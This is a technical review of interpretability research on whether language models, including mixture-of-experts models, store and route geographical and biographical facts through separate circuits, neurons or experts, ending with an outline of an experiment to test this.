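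If a prompt's wording affects which neurons the model uses, that also fits poorly with the claim that models route geographical and biographical facts to separate circuits. If a model sent all geographical questions to one circuit, "The capital of China is" and a paraphrase of it should both go to that circuit. A large geographical circuit could still contain different neurons for different phrasings, but then the category of the fact would explain little about which neurons the model uses.

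### The words just before the answer

A prompt's wording can affect whether a model recalls a fact. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) fine-tuned small models, mainly the 24-layer Pythia-410M, on controlled, mostly fictional facts written as statements such as "The capital of X is Y." Pythia-410M then completed the original form of the sentence correctly for 98% of capitals, but for only 0.2% when the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:". Replacing the final colon with "is" raised this to 81%.

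A second copy of the model received identical training on the facts, but had earlier seen other facts in five formats, including questions and dialogues. It answered 97% of the list prompts, even though none of those formats was the list entry used in the test. This suggests that the first copy had not simply learned the facts too weakly. In a separate experiment on capitals, the earlier training helped even when all the answers in it were wrong. Models can apparently learn how to respond to a type of request separately from the facts needed to answer it.

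The difference in accuracy came from the state at the last position before the answer. When the researchers kept the list prompt but replaced this state at layer 4 with the one from a prompt ending in "is", accuracy rose from 0% to 96%. The reverse swap reduced accuracy on the original form from 99.7% to 2.3%. Replacing the state at the country's name had no effect.

Changing one state in the first quarter of the network turns recall on or off, but this switch doesn't distinguish between kinds of fact. A state from a prompt about a different country's capital restored recall to 95%, and states from prompts about currencies and populations worked almost as well. The researchers also restored recall of capitals to 92% with a single direction, built from the difference between "The value of X is" and "The value of X:", so it contains nothing about capitals.

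Comparing capitals with birth years is especially relevant because one is geographical and the other biographical. In a model that had learned birth years, a direction derived from capitals restored recall to 96.9%, compared with 97.1% for a direction derived from birth years. In a model that had learned capitals, the birth-year direction restored recall to 91.0%, compared with 92.1% for the capitals direction. One signal therefore works for both categories, whereas a router that kept them apart would need a different signal for each.

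The swaps between relations are limited evidence because most of the detailed tests used models that had learned only capitals for their fictional countries. Such a model could hardly name a currency it had never learned, even when given a state from a prompt about currencies. The swaps therefore show that the state enables recall, but they do not rule out that it also helps choose between facts when a model knows several about the same entity.

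The switch may also result from how the models learned. In another experiment, Jang and colleagues trained models on the same sentences but shifted the state before each answer towards the one that a colon-style request produces. When tested without any intervention, these models were 94% accurate on "The capital of X:", compared with 2% after ordinary training and 10% after training with a random shift. This suggests that the model ties a fact to the state in which it learned it, and needs a similar state to retrieve it later. That is closer to lookup by matching than to a router that exists independently of the facts.

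Ordinary pretraining presents most facts in many wordings, so larger models may depend much less on the final word. Even Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 60% of the list prompts without help. When the researchers copied in a working state with the special direction removed, Qwen still reached 94%, while Pythia-410M reached only 1%.

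## Whether geographical and biographical facts use separate circuits

Even if a model adds up contributions instead of routing, it could still store geographical and biographical facts in different components. The usual test is a double dissociation, a term from research on brain injuries. Researchers would look for one set of components whose removal impairs the model's recall of capitals but not occupations, and another set whose removal does the reverse. They need both results because, if they find only the first, capitals may simply be easier to disrupt.

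Most experiments sort facts by relation, not into these two categories, so they provide only parts of the test.

### Neurons for a single relation

*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, by Liu and colleagues, reports the most relevant experiment. They tested Llama-2-7B and the 40-layer Llama-2-13B on 12 relations with more than 300 facts each. Three of the relations are geographical: a landmark's country, a landmark's continent and a company's headquarters. Six are biographical: a person's father, mother, occupation, musical instrument, professional sport and playing position. The other three are a company's chief executive, a product's maker and a star's constellation.

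For each relation, they set aside 50 facts for testing, turned the rest into short questions, and kept those the model answered correctly. They mixed these with four times as many questions about other relations and recorded every neuron's output, averaged over the tokens of the question. They then ranked the questions by each neuron's output and calculated its average precision, which measures how consistently questions about the target relation rank near the top. At each target question in the ranking, they took the share of questions so far that were targets, then averaged these shares. If two of ten questions are targets, and ranking by a neuron's output puts them first and third, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, so its average precision is 0.83. A neuron that has nothing to do with the relation would score about 0.2 over a large set of questions, because one question in five is a target.

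Liu and colleagues took the 3,000 highest-scoring neurons as the relation's neurons. They count each output of an MLP's three weight matrices as a neuron, so the 7B model has 835,584 neurons, and 3,000 is about 0.4% of them. In both models, most of the selected neurons were in the middle layers, where the specialised circuits should be if the routing claim is right.

Zeroing these neurons clearly reduced accuracy on the held-out facts for most relations, while zeroing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The held-out facts had different subjects from those used to find the neurons, so the neurons can't just store facts about particular entities. Zeroing them in the 7B model also impaired answers to translated questions in nearly all of the five other languages tested, so they don't just respond to English phrases either.

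But accuracy fell to zero for only one relation, a landmark's country in the 13B model. Some relations also lost accuracy much more easily than others. In the 7B model, zeroing 50 neurons cut accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%, while accuracy on occupations was still about 20% after zeroing 50,000. Liu and colleagues suspect that a relation with fewer possible answers depends on fewer neurons. The facts that the models still recalled also tended to appear more often in a large public collection of text, although this difference was statistically significant only in the 13B model. A comparison of geographical and biographical facts would therefore have to match them for frequency and number of possible answers, or it could mistake a difference in either for evidence of separate circuits.

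It's also hard to say where one relation's neurons end. In the 7B model, 103 of the held-out facts remained correct when the researchers zeroed a relation's top 1,000 neurons, but not when they zeroed its top 3,000. Zeroing only the additional 2,000 broke 25 of these facts, while the other 78 failed only when all 3,000 neurons were zeroed.

### How one relation's neurons affect other facts

The researchers also zeroed each relation's neurons and tested the model on the other eleven relations. The table gives some of the results.

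| Neurons zeroed | Facts tested | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark's country | Other location relations | little effect | large drop for several |
| Landmark's country | Landmark's continent | improvement | drop |
| Star's constellation | Landmark's continent | drop | drop |
| Company's chief executive | Company's headquarters | slight improvement | slight improvement |
| Athlete's sport | Athlete's position | large drop | large drop |
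| Athlete's position | Athlete's sport | little effect | little effect |

The 13B model has something like a geographical circuit. The neurons for a landmark's country matter for several relations that involve location, and these relations share many neurons. The group includes constellations, so it seems to concern location in general and not geography in the ordinary sense. (A star's constellation is a region of the sky.)

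The 7B model doesn't have this pattern, although Meta trained both models on the same data. A model can evidently learn both kinds of fact without grouping the geographical ones this way.

The evidence for the biographical half of the double dissociation is weaker. The neurons for an athlete's sport also affect recall of the athlete's position, and those for fathers affect recall of mothers, but sports and parents are much narrower categories than biography. In the 13B model, facts about mothers and occupations were also among those most affected by removing neurons for other relations.

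The improvements are also hard to reconcile with fully separate circuits, since removing one such circuit should not affect another. In the 7B model, accuracy on the mother relation rose when the researchers zeroed the neurons for any one of five other relations, most of them not closely related to it. Additive combination may explain this, because an off-topic pathway adds support for wrong answers and removing it can help the right one.

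### How much overlap to expect by chance

In the 7B model, the relations for mothers and fathers share 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, and those for occupations and playing positions share 297. If each relation's neurons were a random sample from the whole model, two relations would share about

3,000 × 3,000 / 835,584 ≈ 11

neurons. By this standard, 297 is 27 times the expected number. But the standard is too low, because the neurons cluster in the middle layers. Two random sets confined to the same half of the layers would share about 22 neurons, and two sets confined to the same quarter would share about 43. Neurons also differ in how much their outputs vary, and any tendency to select the more variable ones would raise the expected overlap again.

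An overlap of 297 would still be hard to explain by clustering alone, and one of 2,053 would be impossible to explain that way. However, the questions about mothers and fathers concern many of the same celebrities, so some of the shared neurons may respond to those people rather than to parenthood. The questions about occupations and playing positions have almost no subjects in common.

Niwa and colleagues use a stricter control for attention heads that respond to the relation. They compare these heads with 20 random sets, each matched to them in the number of heads per layer and in contribution to the output. They also choose the heads on one set of examples and test them on another. A similar control for the Llama neurons would show how much of the damage comes from disrupting the middle layers in general.

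Even a genuine overlap between the neurons for two relations does little to predict whether zeroing one set will impair answers about the other. The relations for chief executives and headquarters share many neurons in the 7B model, yet zeroing the neurons for chief executives slightly improved answers about headquarters.

### Whether the neurons follow the subject or the answer

Liu and colleagues suggest that relations share neurons when they have the same type of subject or answer. For example, a company's chief executive and its headquarters are both facts about a company, and the answer to both "chief executive" and "father" is a person. To test this, they looked for neurons specific to 11 types of subject, using prompts such as "Lincoln has a" that reveal little about the relation. In the 13B model, the neurons for headquarters overlapped with those for cities, and the neurons for a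 landmark's continent overlapped with those for landmarks. But most neurons were specific to either a relation or a type of subject, not both.

If the biographical circuit is a circuit for people, removing the "person" neurons should lower accuracy on questions such as who Tom Hanks's father is or which university Thomas Mann attended. In the 13B model, zeroing the top 3,000 left accuracy on questions about people roughly unchanged, while zeroing the neurons for superheroes or Pokémon caused a large drop. The researchers suggest that knowledge about people may be spread over far more than 3,000 neurons. The method finds dedicated neurons for some narrow types of entity, but no small set that facts about people depend on.

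The location group in the 13B model is also evidence against grouping by subject. Its relations are about different kinds of subject (landmarks, companies and stars), but every answer is a location. The 12 relations do not include birthplace, so the experiment doesn't test whether birthplace would join this group.

### Neurons for a single fact

Earlier work looked for neurons that express individual facts. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT-base, a 12-layer transformer that fills in blanks and can read the words on both sides of them. They gradually raised one MLP neuron's activation from zero to its normal value w and added up the effect on the probability P of the right answer:

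attribution = w × ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

Here P′ is the rate at which P changes with the neuron's activation, and α runs from 0 to 1. The researchers did this for several wordings of each fact and kept only the neurons that scored highly on most wordings.

This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared 0.09. Facts can share only whole neurons, so at least 91% of the pairs with different relations shared none. If all geographical facts used a common set of these neurons, the average for different relations would probably be higher. In the paper's examples, the facts about Ireland's capital and Kuwait's continent share no neurons, although both are geographical. Neither shares any with the fact about the footballer Cao Yunding's birthplace.

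Zeroing a fact's neurons reduced the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. But most of these neurons were in the topmost layers, not the middle ones. The overlap between facts depends heavily on how researchers select neurons. When Dai and colleagues ranked neurons by activation alone, facts with different relations shared 1.92 neurons out of about four. Neurons chosen this way had little effect on the answer, so the shared activity may be unrelated to recalling the facts.

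*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) disputes that such neurons store facts. Balogh applied the same attribution method to the last MLP of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model that predicts the next word, and took the top 20 neurons for each of 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons each appeared on 16 to 19 of the 20 lists, although the prompts had answers as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter". Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. The recurring neurons favour common words such as "the", so removing them apparently leaves more probability for the factual answer. Balogh concludes that they are "routing infrastructure" and that the facts arrive through attention.

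Balogh's "routing" concerns whether the last MLP should adjust a nearly complete prediction. No later layer remains for it to direct, so this is not the routing that the claim requires. The paper also describes its routing program as "diagnostic, not causal". One neuron reliably indicates which of two processing modes is active, but zeroing it changes the model's perplexity by less than 0.1%. If the same neurons are active for nearly every fact, they also can't distinguish geographical facts from biographical ones.

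The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Balogh examined one layer of a different model and did not settle whether the neurons in BERT store facts. Neurons active for every fact would also recur across different wordings of the same fact, so Dai and colleagues' filter would not have removed them. The filter therefore doesn't explain the low overlap in BERT, which may come from the model itself or its other layers.

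Balogh also measured how well the roughly 3,040 other neurons in the last MLP could identify the answer by themselves. The right answer's median rank was 14,960 for capitals, 2,316 for other questions about locations and 1,812 for historical people. The other location questions were therefore much closer to historical people than to capitals. This doesn't fit a division between geography and biography, though each category had only 10 or 15 prompts.

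### Attention heads that serve several relations

The neurons in these studies are all in MLPs. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to find the whole circuit for each relation, including attention heads. They removed one connection at a time and left it out if the log probability of the right answer fell by less than a small threshold. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, the remaining circuits contained less than 10% of the connections but kept over 70% of the model's performance on the examples used to build them.

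The circuit for capitals had 451 connections, the one for a landmark's country had 278 and the one for a person's native language had 92. When tested on new facts, the circuit for a landmark's country put the right answer among the top ten words 36% of the time, compared with 16% for the full model. For capitals, both the circuit and the full model scored zero, so it is unclear whether that circuit handles capitals in general or only the examples used to find it.

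Several circuits shared heads. One head in layer 21 appeared in the circuits for a city's country, a country's language and the birthplace that a person's name suggests. Yao and colleagues class the last of these as a bias, not a fact about a particular person, but its circuit still starts from a person's name and uses a head that they say stores information about countries. Whether the model uses this head seems to depend on the information needed for the answer, not on whether the subject is a person or a place.

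Another head, in layer 7, appeared in the circuits for official languages and official currencies. On a prompt about the official language of France, this head strongly influenced a layer 14 head that carries information from "France" to the end of the prompt. Yao and colleagues hypothesize that the layer 7 head may signal the later one to activate. That would resemble routing, and because the same head is used for languages and currencies, the signal could mark questions about countries in general. However, they did not test whether the head stays inactive on biographical questions.

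Tasks that have little to do with each other can also share heads. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one, the model had to complete a sentence about Matthew and Robert that ended "Robert gave a ring to", where the right answer is "Matthew". In the other, it was given a list of coloured objects and had to name the colour of one. The two circuits shared 25 of the 32 most important heads.

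The tasks differ in subject matter, but both require the model to choose from a list in the prompt and copy the right item. Merullo and colleagues contrast them with a task from earlier research, producing a number greater than a given one, whose circuit had essentially no overlap with the one for names. So heads seem to specialise in an operation more than in a topic. Completing "The capital of Canada" and "the occupation of Marie Curie" requires the same operation, retrieving an attribute of a named entity, which suggests shared heads. But the copying tasks don't involve recalling stored facts, so they support this only by analogy.

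### The division between entities and relations

The evidence is better for a division between information about the entity and information about the relation. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, asked Gemma 2 2B for the capital, currency and language of ten countries. They broke the model's states into features with sparse autoencoders and linked features in adjacent layers if their activations rose and fell together across the prompt. Removing features that are active in many unrelated texts left small groups of linked features.

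One group represented China, another Nigeria, another capitals, and so on. The main China group was the same whether the prompt asked about the capital or the currency. When the researchers switched off the China group and amplified the Nigeria group, the model answered a question about China's capital with "Abuja". Changing the relation from capitals to languages produced "Chinese", and making both changes produced "English". Across all countries, replacing the country worked 96% of the time, replacing the relation 93% and replacing both 90%.

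The model seems to handle geographical questions about capitals, currencies and languages separately, although all three use the same representation of the country. Most of the country groups began in the first layer, and the relation groups concentrated in later layers. The relation groups might promote a kind of answer instead of retrieving facts. When Deng and colleagues switched off the country group in a question about China's capital, the model gave other capitals, such as Madrid and Warsaw. The researchers did not test biographical facts.

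In *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J but added noise to the words that express the relation instead of the subject. The important components were now in higher MLP layers and middle-to-upper attention layers. The apparent location of a fact therefore depends on which part of the prompt researchers disrupt. If they traced a geographical fact from its subject and a biographical fact from its relation, they could find two different locations even if the model used one circuit for both.

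In GPT-J, Wei and colleagues found that one method of editing through the relation succeeded 100% of the time when evaluated from the relation's side, but only 31% of the time from the entity's side. Edits made through the entity succeeded almost 100% of the time from the entity's side and 91% from the relation's. They conclude that models store entity knowledge and relational knowledge separately. That conclusion is stronger than the results support, because most edits made through the entity also worked from the relation's side, and the earlier objection to evidence from editing applies here too.

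### Locations and names during training

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) directly compared two broad groups of facts. They tracked how OLMo-7B, a 32-layer model, learned ten relations, using 40 snapshots from its training and the finished model. For each prompt, they worked backwards from the answer and kept the components whose contributions exceeded a threshold. They then classified each component as general or as specific to entities, to the answers of one relation, or to the answer of one fact.

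The model became more specialised as it learned. The number of attention heads specific to one relation's answers rose from 8 to 78, and the number specific to a single fact's answer rose from 11 to 99. General heads also increased, from 94 to 233, and remained the largest group.

Hakimi and colleagues combined location facts and name facts for most of their analysis because the heads played such similar roles in both. In layers 10 to 18, however, name facts used more heads, and those heads changed roles more often. Nearly all the MLPs played general roles, but the method treats each layer's MLP as one unit, so it would not detect whether location facts and name facts used different neurons in the same layer.

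The main difference was that the model learned location facts faster, reaching 80% accuracy on them after about 25,000 training steps and on name facts after about 70,000. Hakimi and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of prominent people's names in the training data, which makes the right name harder to single out. The model could learn one group of facts sooner without using separate circuits for the two.

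The groups also correspond poorly to geography and biography. In the name facts, the answer is the author of a book, the director of a film or the chief executive of a company, so none has a person as its subject. The only relation about a person's life, an athlete's sport, is in the "location" group, along with countries' official languages. The study compares answers that name a person with a mixture of other answers, and even that contrast made little difference to the heads.

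### Which grouping fits best

Relation describes the specialised MLP neurons better than any other single category. Removing a relation's neurons usually harms performance on that relation most, and facts in BERT share far more neurons within a relation than across relations. But relations also share some components, and the type of answer often explains this overlap better than the type of subject does.

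The clearest evidence about answers comes from *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025). It builds on the linear maps that Hernandez and colleagues used to extract facts from the state at a subject's name. A map that extracted only its own relation should fail on the subjects of other relations. Christ and colleagues tested every map on every relation, mainly in GPT-J. Most maps worked best on their own relation, but several were more than 70% accurate on another one. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, with a university degree and with a personal characteristic partly worked for one another. The maps for the country of a capital city and the country of a food both extracted a more general property, "country of X".

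The maps have so much in common that the researchers could compress 47 of them, totaling 788 million parameters, into a model with fewer than a million. The smaller model still extracted facts more accurately than their baselines. But not all transfer between maps reflects a shared meaning. The map for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because a word like "biggest" starts the same way as "big". The maps also approximate what the model computes without identifying the heads or neurons that compute it. Still, Christ and colleagues make a good case that the state at a name represents the country in a similar way for different kinds of subject.

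*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, reports that the range of a relation's possible answers predicts how concentrated its features are in individual attention heads. If a head specialises in continents but not in fathers, the reason might therefore be the number of possible answers rather than a division between geography and biography.

The broad division between geographical and biographical facts fits the evidence worst. Its best support is the location group in Llama-2-13B, but that group includes constellations, has no biographical counterpart and is missing from the 7B model. If circuits depend on the type of answer instead, the circuit for Marie Curie's birthplace should share more components with the circuit for the location of a company's headquarters than with the circuit for her occupation.

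## Mixture-of-experts models, which contain a real router

Mixture-of-experts models replace the single MLP in most or all layers with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Many of the largest language models use this design because it lets developers add parameters without adding much computation per token. Researchers can record every choice the router makes, whereas in an ordinary transformer they can only infer whether anything chooses between circuits.

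### How the router chooses

At each layer, the router takes the state u at one token position and gives every expert a weight:

g = softmax(Wu + b)

The matrix W has one row for each expert, and b is a learned offset. The model keeps the k experts with the largest weights and adds their outputs to the residual stream:

output = Σⱼ gⱼ Eⱼ(u), summed over the k chosen experts

Here Eⱼ(u) is the output of expert j. In Qwen 1.5-MoE, a 24-layer model from Alibaba, the router chooses four of 60 experts in each layer. The model also has a shared expert that processes every token. OLMoE has 16 layers and no shared expert, and its router chooses eight of 64 experts in each layer.

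The router makes part of the routing claim directly observable. If geographical and biographical facts had separate experts, the routing weights would favor different experts for "The capital of Canada is" and "Marie Curie worked as". Researchers could also change the category information in an early state and see whether the selected experts change.

But having a router does not make the claim true. The router handles every token in every layer, and it may sort them by spelling or grammar. It also does not directly control the attention heads, which carry out much of the fact retrieval.

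A router also resembles lookup by matching, because each row of W works like a neuron's key. If wⱼ is the row for expert j, the expert's score before the softmax is the sum of an identity term wⱼ · e, a category term wⱼ · c and the offset, just like a neuron's match. The router sorts by category if the category term usually determines which experts are selected, and by entity if the identity term usually does. Nobody seems to have published this calculation for geographical and biographical facts.

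### Blocking the experts for capitals and birthplaces

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing this in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*. They adapted Yu and Ananiadou's value score by scaling each neuron's output by its expert's weight. For each relation, they found the 100 highest-scoring neurons and ranked the routed experts by how many of these neurons each contained.

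They then blocked the top one, five or ten experts and measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the right answer's rank. A model that always ranks the right answer first scores 1, and one that always ranks it second scores 0.5.

| Model | Relation | None blocked | Top 1 blocked | Top 5 blocked | Top 10 blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5-MoE | Country's capital | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
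| Qwen 1.5-MoE | Country's language | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 1.5-MoE | Birthplace | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| OLMoE | Country's capital | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| OLMoE | Country's language | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| OLMoE | Birthplace | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

In Qwen 1.5-MoE, blocking ten experts cut the score for capitals by 44% and the score for birthplaces by only 5%. Li and colleagues conclude that geographical tasks need concentrated expertise. But the score for countries' languages, which are also geographical facts, hardly moved.

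The contrast also disappears in OLMoE, where the scores fell by 24% for capitals, 27% for birthplaces and 29% for languages. (The paper's abstract gives a "76% drop" for OLMoE, apparently because the score for capitals fell *to* 0.76.) A third model, Mixtral, chooses two of eight larger experts. Blocking ten experts in it lowered the score for capitals by 7% and left the score for birthplaces unchanged.

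Even the result for capitals in Qwen is hard to interpret. Blocking the top five experts caused a drop of only 0.03, so nearly all the damage came after Li and colleagues also blocked the experts ranked sixth to tenth, which they don't name. They didn't block ten random experts for comparison either, so they can't tell how much of the damage was general disruption.

### Whether the two relations have different experts

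In Qwen, expert 59 in layer 20 ranks first for both capitals and birthplaces. Li and colleagues describe it as a generalist that recognises "Canada" as a geographical entity, but that doesn't explain why it also ranks first for birthplaces. In OLMoE, the two relations share three of their top five experts.

For Qwen, the overlap between capitals and birthplaces depends on which of the paper's two lists of experts one uses. In the longer list, they share only expert 59 among their top five. The shorter list gives three experts for birthplaces, all of which are among the longer list's top five for capitals. In the longer list, birthplaces also share more experts with languages than capitals do, the opposite of what one would expect from a geographical circuit.

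For each relation, Li and colleagues blocked only that relation's experts, both in the main results and in the appendix, so they did not test for a double dissociation.

The birthplace relation may not be biographical. It is labelled "name_birthplace" in the data, and Li and colleagues took it from a collection by Hernandez and colleagues that includes biases as well as facts. The label may mean the birthplace that a person's name suggests, which Yao and colleagues class as a bias. If so, the experiment contains no clear biographical relation to compare with capitals.

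### How attention affects the choice of expert

All the experts that Li and colleagues list for capitals and birthplaces in Qwen are in layers 16 to 23 of 24, too late to count as early routing. However, their score, like direct logit attribution, can miss early experts that only prepare the state for later layers.

Changing the router's inputs by suppressing head 12 in layer 19 of Qwen reduced the average weight of the top four experts by 54% and the mean reciprocal rank by 29%. Forcing the model to use expert 59 in layer 20 brought the mean reciprocal rank back to 85% of its original value. If the head was still suppressed, this recovered about half of the loss.

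This is evidence that attention influences which experts contribute and that their contribution matters for the answer. But the head and the expert are both in the last quarter of the model, and the paper doesn't break the results down by relation. Expert 59 leads for both capitals and birthplaces, so activating it can't be what separates them. The paper also reports that a head in layer 22 influences an expert in layer 21, which is impossible within a single pass through the model, so at least one of those labels must be wrong.

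About 75% of the 100 most important neurons in Qwen belong to the shared expert, which the router can't switch off. Within this expert, the important neurons for capitals and languages typically overlap by less than 5%. A model can therefore have neurons specialised for different relations inside a block that every token passes through. Liu and colleagues found similar neurons in ordinary transformers.

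The routed experts are still essential. With only the shared expert running, the right answer was among Qwen's top ten words on 3% of prompts. Adding the router's top-ranked expert raised this to 82%, while adding its second-ranked expert instead raised it to only 4%. The router's selection evidently matters for recall, but this experiment doesn't show what that selection is based on.

### Experts for individual facts

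Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, ran the kind of control that Li and colleagues left out. They tested two larger models, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on the same factual questions in 12 to 42 languages. A model often answered a question correctly in only some of the languages. For each question, they looked for experts that received more weight in the languages where the model was right.

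They found an average of about 20 experts per question in GLM-4.5-Air and 17 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, out of roughly 6,000 in each model. To mute an expert, they lowered its router score to the minimum, so the model used others in its place. Muting a question's own experts made 48.0% of previously correct answers wrong in GLM-4.5-Air and 35.5% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Muting the experts for another question chosen at random made only 7.3% and 7.4% wrong, hardly more than muting random experts.

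So the choice of experts matters for recalling individual facts. Most of the experts identified for a question were unique to it, and they were spread fairly evenly over the layers examined. If the model sent all geographical questions to one set of experts, those questions should share more experts than they do.

The method would probably miss such a set, though. Bandarkar and colleagues wanted experts for particular facts, so they excluded any expert that was among the most heavily used for more than 5% of a dataset's questions. An expert for geography in general could easily exceed that limit. They also left out the first five or six layers, where they expected language processing rather than knowledge, so the study can't test early routing.

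Increasing the weight of a question's experts in every language did not help the models answer. The researchers suggest that these experts also need information from earlier components. If that's right, retrieving a fact requires both choosing the correct expert and sending it a state that already contains the right content.

### What experts specialise in

If geographical facts had their own experts, researchers studying what experts do in general should also find them. These researchers disagree about what experts do, but a geography expert would fit poorly with any of the main positions.

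Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that experts perform narrow tasks. They gave a language model 20 passages on which an expert had an especially large effect and asked it to describe the expert's role in one sentence. A second model then used that description to distinguish ten passages where the expert was active from ten where it wasn't. For most experts, the second model scored above 0.8 out of 1.

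One expert in layer 15 of OLMoE closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. Another, in layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. Some experts therefore respond to geographical content, but they cover only a small part of geography.

The most relevant example is an expert in layer 9 of OLMoE that responds to non-Western names. Its test sentences mention both Tokyo and Narendra Modi. Herbst and colleagues looked more closely and found that it seems to detect fragments such as "iy" and "awa" rather than the meaning of the names. The router could therefore send a person and a place with similarly spelled names to the same expert.

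*RouterInterp*, by Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), challenges the idea that one description can explain an expert. For each expert, they used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would choose it, then sorted descriptions of the features into about 50 groups by meaning. The features of an expert with a single domain would all fall into one group, while random features would fall into about 16.6 groups. On average, an expert's features fell into 10.8 groups in layer 15 of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A typical expert's features are thus somewhat related but cover many separate topics.

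The two studies may be less opposed than they look. Herbst and colleagues selected passages where an expert's output was large, while Lasy and colleagues asked what makes the router choose an expert. An expert can have one obvious speciality and still receive plenty of other text. One expert in the study by Herbst and colleagues promotes terms from role-playing games, such as "raid" and "spell", but most of the tokens it receives are ordinary words like "and" and "of".

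Lasy and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that training would produce a geography expert. Developers usually train the router to spread tokens evenly so that no expert goes unused. If a training batch contains mostly geographical text, this training pushes the router to divide that text among many experts. Unrelated topics rarely occur together, so they can share an expert with little interference.

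A third position is that much of the experts' work doesn't depend on the domain. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, tested three models on exam questions from nine broad domains, including mathematics, law and the humanities. In each layer, they found a "standing committee" of two to five experts that ranked highly in nearly every domain. In the layers they present as representative, the committee took between 30% and 70.5% of the total routing weight.

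However, they recorded these weights only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice questions often end in the same few words, which would make the domains look more alike. Suppressing a committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite cut its accuracy from 39% to between 3% and 12%, but they did not compare this with suppressing other experts. Expert 59 in Li and colleagues' results ranks highly for capitals, languages and birthplaces, so it could belong to such a committee.

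This position is compatible with Bandarkar and colleagues' results, even though both studies used Qwen3-30B-A3B. A few experts could receive most of the router's weight on every question, while others with much less weight supply the specific fact needed to answer it.

### Why early routers mostly follow the token

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, by Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), explains expert choice by the geometry of the model's states. Because the router only multiplies the state by a matrix, two states h₁ and h₂ that are close together must receive similar scores:

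‖Wh₁ − Wh₂‖ ≤ ‖W‖ ‖h₁ − h₂‖

Here ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The reverse doesn't hold, because the matrix can map two different states to the same output. If a model sends Canada and Marie Curie to different experts, its states for them must differ, but those states may still be very different even if it sends both to the same experts.

Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, found a similar mixture of order and overlap in six models. Different experts receive heavily overlapping sets of states, yet the chosen experts still fit a token better than comparable alternatives do. Experts therefore seem to specialize by degree more than by handling separate sets of states.

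In early layers, the state is still mostly the token's own vector, so the router's choice of experts should depend mostly on the token. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick checked this in gpt-oss-20b by putting the word "apple" in everyday text and in computer code. The first layer selected many of the same experts in both contexts, and the overlap shrank in later layers. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) found in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* that, in models with a specially designed router, early layers separated tokens by word frequency and deeper layers by grammatical class.

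This is a problem for the routing claim even in models that certainly have a router. At "Canada", an early router would choose much the same experts whether the question was about the country's capital or its currency. It might choose different experts for "Canada" and "Curie", but it would also do so for "Canada" and "France", so the first difference wouldn't show that it separates places from people.

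### A theory of routing by relation

*A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can route facts by relation. The model has one layer, two attention heads and one expert for each relation, and its router sends each token to a single expert. Each relation consists of some sentence templates, such as "X is spoken widely in Y", and a table of facts to fill them.

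One head encodes the template and ignores the subject, while the other encodes only the subject. The router reads the template part and picks the expert for that relation, which looks up the subject in its own table. An expert needs at most

L × T + N neurons

where L is the maximum length of a template, T is the number of templates for the relation and N is the maximum number of facts. With five templates of up to ten words and 200 facts, that comes to 250 neurons.

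The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. It also relies on the wording to identify the relation. In one of the paper's examples, "Paris is in France" and "English is spoken widely in Canada" belong to different relations. After "Paris is" or "English is", a router that does not use the subject cannot distinguish the two relations. The causal mask places the same limit on "Marie Curie was born in".

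The theory also differs from the routing claim in that the relation alone selects the expert, and the entity is only the content that the expert looks up. Each relation has its own expert, and nothing groups capitals with landmarks or occupations with birthplaces.

Nandakumar and colleagues then trained one-layer models on synthetic sentences built from Wikidata facts. With ordinary training, the router spread each relation over many experts, and adding the usual load balancing didn't change that. A clear match between relations and experts appeared only when the researchers trained the router to send each token to an assigned expert. Accuracy was similar in all three cases, so routing facts by relation made little difference to how well these models recalled them.

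## How to test whether early layers route facts

Researchers have already used most of the techniques needed to test the whole routing claim. The experiment must show that geographical and biographical facts depend on different components before it can test whether an early state determines which of those components contribute. It has six steps: choose the facts, find candidate circuits, ablate each circuit, swap the category information in the early state, block the path from that state to the circuits, and repeat the measurements with controls.

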